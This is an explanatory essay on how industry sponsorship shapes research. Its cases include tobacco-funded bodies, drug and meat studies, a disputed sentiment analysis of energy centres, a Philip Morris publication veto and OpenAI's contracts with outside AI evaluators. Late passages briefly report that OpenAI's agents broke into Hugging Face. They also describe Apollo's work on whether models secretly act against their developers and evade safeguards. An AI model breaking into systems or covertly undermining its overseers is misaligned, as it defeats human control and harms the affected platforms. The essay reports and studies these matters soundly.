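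The tobacco industry also funded research on genetic causes of cancer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite this as a case in which companies supported favourable research without corrupting individual scientists. The funding combined selection with distraction, because the companies chose scientists who were already interested in a cause other than smoking.

Legal settlements in the late 1990s forced the council and two other industry bodies to close. A federal court later found that the companies had engaged in a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public", and barred American tobacco companies from setting up such bodies again. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) notes that this litigation did not bind Philip Morris International, which launched its own foundation in 2017.

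The council is therefore strong evidence that companies can use research as a deliberate distraction. It is weaker evidence about a company that funds research into its own product's risks, because the council was meant to draw attention away from such risks.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The new foundation promised much more independence than the council had. According to its profile on the World Economic Forum website, its bylaws gave it an independent research agenda, ownership of its data and freedom to publish, and barred the tobacco industry from influencing how it spent its money. But the original pledge agreement tied the money from its only funder, Philip Morris International, to one subject, tobacco harm reduction, which in practice means encouraging smokers to switch to less dangerous products, such as e-cigarettes or devices that heat tobacco without burning it.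 Philip Morris International sells such devices. Like BP at Berkeley, the company had chosen the general subject before anyone proposed a project.

van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019), in *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, examined the foundation's governing documents and disputed its claim to independence. In 2020 the foundation amended the pledge agreement, replacing "free from influence" with "free from improper influence". A new clause confirmed that the foundation could exchange information with the company to advance its purpose. Donors and recipients do normally talk to each other, so the clause alone does not prove interference. But the new wording was a weaker promise, because it left room for influence that the parties considered proper.

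The company's payments also fell well below the original pledge, to $45 million in 2020 and $17.5 million in 2022, according to TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. The foundation's staff had good reason not to displease the company, although the figures do not show whether this affected any grant.

Legg and colleagues collected more than 700 documents and other items about the foundation over four years. They searched the papers it had funded for seven kinds of research that earlier studies had identified as "safe" for industry, and found examples of all seven. One survey, for instance, asked smokers about their personal reasons for smoking but left out advertising and packaging. Other papers presented e-cigarettes and similar products as solutions, or described tobacco regulation as ineffective.

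The analysis shows that the foundation's papers stayed within a subject that suited the company, but Legg and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show that independent papers on harm reduction would have done so less. One of their categories was research on reducing a product's harm rather than its use, which describes almost any study of harm reduction. Two of the three researchers had also developed the list of categories. Many of the facts about the foundation come from their colleagues in tobacco control at the University of Bath, who run TobaccoTactics, so the two sources are not independent. The payments and contract terms are easier to trust because they come from the foundation's own tax returns and agreements.

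### The foundation's centres

The foundation called the units it funded "centres of excellence", but several had only loose connections to a university. Its largest commitment in Italy went to ECLAT, a company spun off from the University of Catania, for a centre that Riccardo Polosa had set up in Catania in March 2018. Polosa already advocated harm reduction and had received a grant of nearly €1 million from Philip Morris International in 2017 to study its heated tobacco products, according to TobaccoTactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Centres of Excellence*. This fits industrial selection well, because the foundation did not need to persuade Polosa of anything.

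In May 2018, the foundation made its first award to the Catania centre, of about $131,000. Its 2019 tax return listed $8 million already paid to the centre and another $22.9 million promised.

In Auckland the foundation funded a centre on smoking among indigenous peoples, led by Marewa Glover, a Māori public health researcher. By its 2019 return, the foundation had paid the centre $1.8 million and committed another $7.3 million. Glover had argued before the grant that tobacco taxes fell unfairly on Māori, and the centre's first report estimated how much Māori spent on tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The tobacco industry also opposes such taxes, but that does not make Glover's concern about their cost to poor families insincere or wrong.

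Two smaller centres stopped receiving money from the foundation long before the pledge ended. A research group in Glasgow, which had separated from the city's university in 2011, got about $93,000 and nothing further in 2019. The University of Cape Town accepted $70,800 to set up a centre on smoking and mental health, and had received $24,517 by May 2019. After pressure from staff in its health sciences faculty, it refused further money and began drafting a ban on tobacco funding.

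Philip Morris International paid the foundation $140 million in 2023, the year the company left. Of this, $122.5 million was a lump sum for the future, enough for the foundation to continue at $17.5 million a year until 2030. In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. Any centre it still supported now depended on how the foundation spent a fixed sum, rather than on further payments from the company. TobaccoTactics' account of the centres contains little after 2020, so it does not show which of them survived the change.

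### The case for studying harm reduction

Derek Yach, the foundation's first president, called the funding "less … a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest", arguing that the company and the public both wanted to reduce the damage done by smoking. Many smokers fail to quit, and doctors need to know whether switching to another product would help them. On this view, someone has to pay for the research, and a company that profits from cigarettes is an appropriate source. Tobacco Asia, a trade magazine, presented the foundation as a response to changes in policy and science, with strict protections against conflicts of interest.

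This is a good argument for studying harm reduction, but it does not settle how much of a field's effort should go to harm reduction or who should choose the researchers. A company that sells heated tobacco gains more from evidence that switching works than from evidence that higher taxes or plain packaging work. A public funder could support studies of all three and compare the results.

The refusal to cooperate may have made selection worse. The World Health Organization (WHO) told governments and the public health community not to work with the foundation, according to *Public health round-up*, and many universities stayed away. Researchers who objected to tobacco money therefore did not apply, so the remaining applicants were more comfortable with the industry. Refusing may still have been right, because it kept the company from benefiting from the universities' reputations. But a boycott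 leaves a sponsor with more sympathetic applicants, even if the sponsor did not seek them.

### From tobacco to technology

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They identified four shared purposes: to appear socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence scientists' research questions, and to find sympathetic academics who might be useful. The last of these resembles industrial selection. The comparison showed that the two industries used similar tactics, but it could not show that the effects on research were the same. Technology companies also fund computer science because they need its graduates and its results.

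Abdalla and Abdalla wrote before ChatGPT made AI companies' own models a main subject of safety research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent version of the argument, explicitly using the ideas of selection and distraction. One example is a study of the 2020 American election by academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook. An independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The lead academics already had ties to Meta. They could choose their own team, but only from researchers who had worked with the company on an earlier project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

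Their examples of distraction concern users' behaviour. Facebook researchers argued in a published study that users were more responsible for political polarisation than the company's algorithm. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing false stories. Such work may be useful, since users do spread false stories, but it directs attention away from the platforms' design.

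Technology companies can produce the same shift without funding anyone, by controlling which data they release. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that platforms have released some data on what users post, but very little on what their algorithms show people. Outside researchers have therefore studied users more than platforms. The comparison with tobacco companies understates this power, because doctors could count deaths among smokers without a company's permission.

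The comparison is too harsh in other respects. A court found that tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public, but there is much less evidence about why technology companies fund universities. Smoking also has no health benefit to offset its harms. Social media and AI have many effects, some of them good, so a neutral funder might also support research on their benefits or on how people use them.

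Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, because academics often cannot study the companies' products without company data. Most of their examples come from social media, and they offer little direct evidence on which problems AI safety researchers choose to study.

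## Whether sponsored centres favour their sponsors in their findings

A company that lets a centre choose its own topics can still get the answers it wants. Sheldon Krimsky called the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor the "funding effect", according to Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026). Detecting it requires comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same question.

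A sponsor's money can change which questions researchers study (an agenda effect) without making their findings favour the sponsor (a funding effect), because researchers can answer a sponsor's preferred question honestly. A funding effect can also occur without an agenda effect. For example, if two groups test the same AI model for deception and the group with company money reports less of it, the money may have influenced that group's findings.

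Most of the work of the Center for Indoor Air Research, which five tobacco companies funded, came close to a pure agenda effect. Its peer-reviewed projects covered questions such as whether carpets gave off harmful fumes or whether a plant improved the air in an office. Lisa Bero recounted in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that none of them focused on second-hand smoke. The findings about carpets could have been entirely correct. The centre also funded research on second-hand smoke, but without peer review, and the results appeared in court cases.

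### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Bero, both then at the University of California, published a comparison of reviews that addressed nearly the same question. They searched two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers for reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, and found 106 from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Ten of the other 75 (13 per cent) reached that conclusion, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

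The BMJ also reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This must be a ratio of odds rather than percentages, because 94 per cent is only about seven times 13 per cent. The industry-linked reviews split 29 to 2, or odds of 14.5 to 1, while the others split 10 to 65, or about 0.15 to 1. The ratio of the two is about 94, and adjusting for other factors presumably brought it down to 88. The exact figure means little, because only two industry-linked reviews dissented and one more would have cut the unadjusted ratio from 94 to 61, but the gap between 94 and 13 per cent is harder to dismiss.

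The evidence that passive smoking is harmful grew between 1980 and 1995, so an honest author could have doubted the danger at the start of that period and accepted it by the end. Barnes and Bero therefore accounted for each article's year of publication, its topic and whether it was peer reviewed. Only the authors' ties to the tobacco industry were associated with an article's conclusion.

The evidence left the reviewers room for judgement, but chance disagreement would not have divided them so neatly by affiliation. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that a large European study later put the extra risk of lung cancer for non-smokers married to smokers at 16 per cent, a difference small enough to be difficult to measure.

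The same division could arise if the companies hired scientists who already doubted the danger. The companies certainly recruited reviewers. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London, which record a proposal for teams of scientists around the world to review the literature or do their own research "to keep the controversy alive".

In at least one case, though, a review's conclusions about second-hand smoke changed after the sponsor had read a draft. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compared two drafts of the industry-funded review with the published version and examined Philip Morris executives' comments on the first draft. The same authors wrote each version, so the selection of authors cannot explain the change.

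A sponsor can also benefit from how researchers analyse their data. The tobacco industry cited its 16 Cities Study as evidence that people breathed in less smoke at work than at home, and argued that workplace bans were therefore unnecessary. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) found in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* that the same data, analysed differently, supported the opposite conclusion.

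Barnes and Bero suspected that the industry was trying to flood the literature with favourable reviews. The industry's reviews raised the share denying the harm from 13 per cent of the 75 independent reviews to 37 per cent of all 106. Readers could seldom have discounted the industry's contribution, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

### Drugs, devices and meat

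The tobacco result is extreme. Medicine is a better guide to the usual size of the effect, because researchers run many trials on similar questions and disclose the funding for most of them. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, pooled the research on drugs and devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, its review covered 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

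Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The comparable ratio for the passive-smoking reviews is seven. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared reports of side effects, too few to settle whether sponsorship affected those reports.

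These ratios do not prove that money distorted anything. Companies might mainly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case their trials should succeed more often. But conclusions should then match results as often in sponsored studies as in others, and they matched 17 per cent less often. This finding rests on only six papers, but it is the part of the review that companies' choice of promising drugs explains least well.

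Poor technique does not explain the pattern either. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A peer reviewer looking for sloppy methods would therefore be unlikely to find a problem. A company can still get a favourable result from a well-run trial, for example by testing its treatment against a weak rival, even if few doctors would have been interested in that comparison.

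A recent review of research on meat shows how easily an agenda effect can inflate an apparent funding effect. Navid Teimouri and colleagues at the University of Queensland examined 500 studies of meat and health, 78 of which had industry involvement. Food Politics reported that those 78 were 16 times more likely to reach conclusions favourable to meat. But studies of meat and health address many different questions. If the industry paid for studies of protein and muscle while public funders paid for studies of bowel cancer, the two groups' conclusions would differ even if every study were accurate. The review, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, advises readers to evaluate a study's design, methods and results rather than rely on its conclusion.

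### A million sentences from energy centres

Evidence about individual sponsored studies is hard to apply to university centres. A drug trial usually has an identifiable sponsor, while a centre may pool company gifts with other income and spend the money on many reports. There is also much less research on sponsorship outside medicine and tobacco. Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia* reports that one team searched about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding and found only seven that discussed fossil fuels.

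One study has compared university centres themselves. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) analysed reports from 26 energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They classed three as heavily funded by fossil fuel companies: Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, the MIT Energy Initiative and Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy. The other 23 were the comparison group. The reports contained 1,168,194 sentences in total. According to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, there were 1,706 reports, dating from 2009 to 2020.

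The three fossil-funded centres wrote more warmly about natural gas than about renewable energy, while other centres wrote more warmly about solar and hydroelectric power than about gas. Almond and colleagues also compared the three centres' publications with those of two American gas industry groups, and could not distinguish between them in their warmth towards gas. The fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were also more positive when they named a company that funded the centre.

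The classification depended on what the centres disclosed. Many published nothing about their donors, so some of the 23 may have had undisclosed fossil fuel money. If such money does make a centre more favourable towards gas, hidden donations would have made the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true one. But the three centres are also more prominent than the rest and more open about their donors, and either trait might be associated with a different style of writing.

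### How the scoring works

A million sentences were too many to read, so Almond and colleagues used VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a program designed for social media posts. It uses a list of just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and its score is the average of their ratings. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, according to *Rules for sentiment classification* (O'Connor, 2020), a university lecture that reproduces part of Hutto and Gilbert's paper.

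VADER adds up the scores of the listed words in a sentence, after five adjustments. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words such as "extremely" strengthen a score, while "marginally" weakens it. Words after "but" count for more than words before it. A negation such as "isn't" among the three preceding words reverses a score. The program then divides the total, S, by √(S² + 15), which gives a number between −1 and +1. A result of 0.05 or more counts as positive.

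None of these steps identifies what a sentence praises or blames. Bordoff and Heal showed this in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) with the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas," which VADER scored as strongly positive, at 0.735.

That score comes partly from the word "natural". VADER's public word list scores "happy" at 2.7 and "natural" at 1.5, which add up to 4.2, and 4.2/√(4.2² + 15) is 0.735. The word "natural" therefore raises the score of any sentence about natural gas. A sentence with no other listed word gets 1.5/√(1.5² + 15), or 0.36, well above the threshold for a positive score. This would explain why VADER gave positive scores to plain facts, such as the share of buildings that use natural gas for heating. "Solar", "wind" and "oil" are not on the list, so they do not raise a sentence's score.

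Unless Almond and colleagues corrected for this, gas started with a bonus over renewables at every centre. That undermines the finding that the three centres preferred gas. It weakens the comparison between centres less, because the bonus was the same at all of them. The bonus also cannot explain why solar and hydroelectric power beat gas at the other 23 centres, since it favoured gas there too.

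### Bordoff and Heal's criticism

According to Jason Bordoff's *Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies*, he and Geoffrey Heal both work at Columbia, and Bordoff is the founding director of its energy centre. They were therefore defending a centre that the study had classed as fossil-funded and whose financial partners include BP, ExxonMobil and Chevron. Almond is also a professor at Columbia, in the same school as the centre. Bordoff's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the criticism carefully, but anyone can repeat the main tests.

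About a third of the 1,556 passages containing "natural gas" that Almond and colleagues had extracted from 87 Columbia reports were not proper sentences. The fragments included tables, page headers, footnotes and text that the software had stitched together from adjacent columns. VADER gave almost 80 per cent of them a positive score.

The fragments change the result only slightly. VADER scored 68 per cent of all the passages as positive. If a third of the passages were fragments and 80 per cent of those were scored positive, then about 62 per cent of the real sentences were scored positive. The other centres' reports probably produced fragments too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

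Bordoff and Heal then gave the same 1,556 passages to ChatGPT and asked what sentiment each expressed towards natural gas. ChatGPT classed 24 per cent as positive, 65 per cent as neutral and 11 per cent as negative. VADER's figures for neutral and negative were 16 per cent each. This is good evidence that VADER overestimated how positively Columbia wrote about gas. ChatGPT makes mistakes too, though, and a sample scored by human readers would have been a useful check on both.

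ChatGPT classed 24 per cent of Columbia's sentences about gas as positive, but Bordoff and Heal did not run the other centres' sentences through it, so the figure is not evidence that Columbia wrote about gas in the same way as they did. The gap between Columbia and the other centres would disappear if ChatGPT also classed 24 per cent of their sentences as positive, but would remain, on a better measure, if it classed 10 per cent as positive. Even on ChatGPT's figures, Columbia's positive sentences about gas outnumbered its negative ones by more than two to one.

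Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. Columbia's centre studies energy markets and foreign policy as well as climate change. In *Comments on Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal point out that many of the 23 comparison centres concentrate on sustainability, and that the study left out Harvard's Belfer Center, whose subjects are closer to Columbia's. A report on Russian pipelines will contain words such as "security" and "growth", while a report on methane leaks will contain "damage" and "risk". VADER would score the first as more positive even if both authors had the same opinion of gas.

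If this explains the gap, the study did not find a funding effect. It may still have found an agenda effect, because a centre that depends on oil and gas companies might choose to write about pipelines rather than leaks. Or the companies might have funded Columbia because it already studied their markets.

Bordoff and Heal also accused Almond and colleagues of passing over awkward results. The centres with less fossil fuel money were more favourable towards oil than the three fossil-funded ones. If companies simply bought praise for their products, the fossil-funded centres should have been more favourable, because most of the companies concerned earn far more from oil than from gas. The companies might care more about the reputation of gas, which they have promoted as a cleaner bridge to renewable energy, but that explanation would need separate testing. The less dependent centres were also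 more favourable towards gas than towards wind. The bonus for "natural" might explain the wind result, but not the oil result, which compares the same word across two groups of centres.

Almond and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) say they have since released a further paper that reaches the same conclusion about the Columbia centre. They also describe the companies' contributions as general-use gifts, which rules out one form of control but does not show whether the funding affected the findings.

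Most of these objections do not apply to the finding about named funders. It concerns how the fossil-funded centres wrote about particular companies, so differences in subject between centres matter less. But VADER is especially unreliable here, because a report that thanks ExxonMobil for its "generous support" would get a high score whatever it concluded about the company. VADER gave 0.89 to one Columbia passage that consisted largely of a title page and acknowledgements. One would have to remove every such passage and score the rest again before drawing any conclusion from the result.

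Despite the criticism, the study still shows a difference in wording between three prominent centres and 23 others, though the size of that difference is uncertain. It does not establish that the three centres favoured gas in their conclusions, let alone that company money made them do so. Bordoff and Heal note that the study itself acknowledges that it offers no causal evidence. Their criticism shows that the study's measure was poor, but it does not clear the centres, because a good measure might still find bias.

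### A test that could settle the matter

A stronger design would follow the same centre before and after it gained or lost a major sponsor. This would control for permanent differences between centres, such as Columbia's interest in foreign policy. Researchers would pick a question the centre addressed in both periods, such as whether new gas plants are a sensible replacement for coal. They would then ask several readers who did not know the date or the sponsor to judge each report's conclusion.

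Opinion on gas has shifted everywhere as measurements of methane leaks have improved, so the researchers would also need to compare the centre with similar ones whose funding did not change. Suppose 30 per cent of a centre's reports favoured gas before a company arrived and 45 per cent did afterwards. If the share at the comparison centres rose from 30 to 40 per cent over the same years, only five points of the 15-point rise could be due to the sponsor. The researchers would also have to check whether the centre had started to change before the money came, because an earlier change would point to selection.

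Tracking individual authors would help explain any remaining difference. If the rise in favourable findings came from new recruits, and authors who stayed throughout changed no more than authors elsewhere, the cause was probably hiring. If the same people reached conclusions more favourable to the sponsor on the same question, the money is a more likely explanation. Drafts would be even better evidence, as they were for the review of sudden infant death.

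A test for bias should allow for the possibility that a favourable conclusion is correct. Where a report makes a prediction or an estimate, later evidence can show how accurate it was. Satellites now measure methane leaks much better than older methods did, so researchers could check whether sponsored centres underestimated the leaks by more than independent centres did.

Most of this would take little work, since the reports are already public. The main obstacle is the lack of information about funding. The Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres named the funders in only 23 per cent of the reports they published from 2009 to 2020, and Almond and colleagues found even less information on the size and timing of donations. People outside a centre need the date of a gift to tell which reports came before it.

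## Who decides what is published

Comparing a centre's reports can reveal bias only in published work. A sponsor can also affect whether and when a finding is published, and how much of the evidence is included.

A sponsor can influence what a centre publishes in five ways. A sponsor with a veto can stop a paper altogether, and one with a right of delay can hold it back for a time. A sponsor that may review papers for confidential matter can remove passages but not block the rest. A sponsor that controls access to data or AI models can keep researchers from getting a result at all. Researchers may also censor themselves by dropping or softening a finding before the sponsor asks.

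These powers are listed from the strongest formal power to the weakest, but a weaker one can do more damage. For example, being refused access to the one model worth testing may matter more than a two-month delay.

### A veto at Virginia Commonwealth University

In 2006 Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), a public university, signed a research contract with Philip Morris USA. The New York Times revealed the terms in May 2008. Researchers could not publish or discuss their results without the company's permission, according to *For a Few Dollars More* (2008), a blog post that quotes the newspaper at length. If a journalist asked about the agreement, university officials had to tell the company and decline to comment.

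The company's veto over publication came from the contract's definition of proprietary information, which included "without limitation all work product or other material created by V.C.U." Yet VCU had a rule that "University faculty and students must be free to publish their results". The Las Vegas Sun's *Joe Camel meets academia* (2008) called that rule straightforward. UPI reported that Francis Macrina, VCU's vice-president for research, admitted that many of the contract's provisions broke the university's guidelines.

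VCU did not need Philip Morris's money. The company was paying it $286,000 for research in 2008, about 0.1 per cent of the research grants the university expected that year. According to UPI, the company's research grants to VCU totalled $1.3 million in 2007, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Philip Morris Funds University Research* (2017) gives that figure as the value of the contract. The university may have cared more about the wider relationship. Its president, Eugene Trani, sat on the board of a tobacco-leaf company. The dean of medicine had also drafted a proposal for a health centre with a section on why Philip Morris should support it, according to *After Controversy Over Tobacco Money Funding Medical School, University President Steps Down* (2008). A university spokeswoman said that the dean had written it for any number of possible donors.

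Trani defended the contract in an open letter from VCU (2008). He argued that the newspaper had judged a research services agreement, in which a company asks for particular expertise or facilities, by the standards of investigator-initiated research, in which a professor proposes the question. The company had asked for work on the onset of lung disease and the runoff of nitrogen and phosphorus into rivers. Trani also quoted a clause that "nothing in this agreement shall be construed as prohibiting any publication", but his quotation stopped before the end of the sentence. Macrina told the Richmond Times-Dispatch that the company had 120 days to review a paper, instead of the usual 90, because some of the data belonged to a third party.

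A company that hires a laboratory to study pollution from its own factory is more like a customer than a patron, and the professor has not given up a research question of their own. The Times-Dispatch reported that many universities, including Duke, Cornell and Virginia Tech, gave companies similar rights of review.

But the distinction does not justify these terms. VCU had about nine other services agreements, and *VCU and the Evil Weed*, a critical column published by Bacon's Rebellion in June 2008, reports Macrina saying that none had such strict wording, so a services agreement did not require it. Macrina again pointed to third parties, whom he would not name. Their data might need protection, but that is no reason to forbid officials to discuss the contract. Jonathan Knight of the American Association of University Professors told the same columnist that the two kinds of contract did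 not differ in academic freedom, and that under either a company normally had 30 to 60 days to review a paper. The research subjects also weaken Trani's case, because secrecy is easier to defend for tests of an unreleased product than for research on lung disease, which matters to the public no matter who proposed the research.

The columnist concluded that the research would be published anyway, while the New York Times concluded that Philip Morris alone would decide. One contract can contain both clauses, denying any ban on publishing while classing every result as a secret that staff may not disclose. Rick Solana, a Philip Morris executive, said that once the company's intellectual property was safe, "then it's usually O.K. to publish". By saying "usually", he left the decision with the company. None of these accounts describes a paper that Philip Morris stopped, so the case is good evidence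 that the company had the power to suppress research, but not that it used that power.

In July 2008 Macrina told a public meeting that the university had made a mistake and would sign no more agreements that supported secrecy.

Philip Morris accepted nearly the opposite terms at the University of Virginia, 70 miles away. Its $25 million agreement there in 2007 encouraged researchers to publish before sharing results with the company, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *No smoky backroom deals with Philip Morris*. *UoV tobacco research program* (2025) explains that the university sent the company annual progress reports, which could not contain unpublished results. This comparison partly supports Trani, because the University of Virginia was to choose its own research, whereas Philip Morris had ordered the work at VCU. It also shows that the company would pay for research it could not see in advance.

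Outsiders can learn whether a sponsor has a veto over publication if they can get its contract. The New York Times had to use Virginia's freedom of information law to get one. To find out whether the sponsor has used its veto, outsiders would need a list of every project it funded, made at the start, to compare with the papers that followed. Some projects produce no paper because they fail, so the sponsor's letters about unpublished projects would also help distinguish failures from vetoes.

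### When a delay does harm

All ten energy contracts that Washburn examined kept the university's right to publish, but several allowed long delays, up to seven months in one case and a year in another. Carnegie Mellon's standard terms allow 90 days in total. These are maximums, and the actual delays may have been much shorter. Many of the contracts also gave weak protection to researchers who wanted to share data with colleagues, so a paper could appear on time and still be hard to check.

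Briefly delaying a paper to file a patent does little harm. Most countries refuse a patent on an invention that a paper has already described, so the university has to file before publishing. A better enzyme for making biofuel, for example, is about as useful two months later. The delay mainly hurts young researchers who need the paper to get a job.

Delaying a safety warning is different because people keep using the product in the meantime. If a chatbot has a million medical conversations a month, and researchers find that it gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, users receive 100 dangerous answers a month. They would receive about 200 during a 60-day publication delay and 1,200 during a year's delay. The delay does users almost no harm if the company fixes the fault in the first week, but it protects only the company if the fault is left alone.

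Publishing immediately can also be more dangerous than waiting. A paper that explains how to get weapons instructions out of a model helps attackers until the company has fixed the flaw. In September 2026, OpenAI published seven principles for outside safety assessors and asked, among other things, for time to fix the problems they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable if the delay ends on a fixed date, but a delay that lasts until the company has solved the problem would let it block publication of any fault it cannot or will not fix.

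Delay is the easiest of the five to measure. A university could record when the sponsor received each draft and when the sponsor cleared it for publication. If the sponsor held results it liked for 30 days and results it disliked for 300, the time needed to file patents would be a poor explanation for the difference.

### What counts as confidential

How much a company can cut under a right to remove confidential information depends on how the contract defines "confidential". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside organisations that test its models before release. Under these contracts, the testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the terms of the contract and the testers' own work product.

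On paper, OpenAI's terms are close to the VCU contract, since the researchers' own results are confidential and the company must approve their release. Most of the testers OpenAI names are not universities, but a university safety centre would want to study the same models. The terms also differ from VCU's in important ways. OpenAI published the clauses itself, and another excerpt ends most of the secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets academic papers use results from models that are already public. OpenAI says it reviews papers for confidentiality and factual accuracy and that payment never depends on the results. Several testers have published reports after such a review, including METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models. Accuracy checks can catch mistakes, but they also let the company dispute an interpretation before readers see it.

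In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial secrets,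 which can lead to arguments and redactions.

Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the agreements that followed fit its account. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control of its report, but that OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), add that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot use what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

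Both organisations may tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "an essential part of this pilot". This is clearly better than silent removal because readers who know that evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight, although it does not let them check the conclusion.

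Comparing the draft with the published version would show what a company removed. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the staff who asked for the redactions can make that comparison. Transluce says the committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governing structure, so a university or public agency would be a better place to keep the draft.

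### Free to publish, but unable to test

A researcher who is free to publish may still depend on the company for access to the material they study. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They are not allowed to publish results about such internal models, and OpenAI decides whether they get more access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run, OpenAI's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by reward).

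In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Safety researchers complained that the pilots fell far short of this, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen over time. Transluce agreed that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

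These limits can affect a conclusion without anyone editing a report. Apollo wants to know whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo might then have to publish an inconclusive result even if the safeguards had failed, and that result is much less damaging to a company than a finding of failure.

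Companies have good reasons to restrict access, including their customers' privacy and the risk of model theft. The best evidence of whether they also restrict access to avoid scrutiny would be a public list of what researchers asked for, what the company refused and why. Transluce plans to report its requests and the answers it receives. With several years of such lists, one could check whether researchers who published awkward findings got less access afterwards.

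University researchers who study released models with ordinary credits face fewer limits on what they publish, but they cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally. If the worst failures occur in internal models, an unlimited right to publish will not help a university centre find them.

### Self-censorship

Self-censorship begins once researchers have a finding, whereas anticipation affects their choice of topic. It appears in no contract clause and often in no letter. A tenured scientist at VCU called the limits on publication "completely unacceptable in the research world" but would not be named, for fear of retribution against junior colleagues. About 20 people spoke at the public meeting in July 2008, many without giving their names. Macrina had told the columnist in June that there was no overriding fear on campus, though he added that few people knew about the contract.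 One professor of pharmaceutical sciences said that corporate research had never endangered his integrity. All this is evidence that some staff were afraid to criticise the university in public, but not that anyone held back a result.

Evaluators of AI models have a reason to be careful about what they publish even when they take no money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, which removes one source of pressure. But it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much it gets. The first pilot began in December 2026, so there is no report yet to check for signs of caution.

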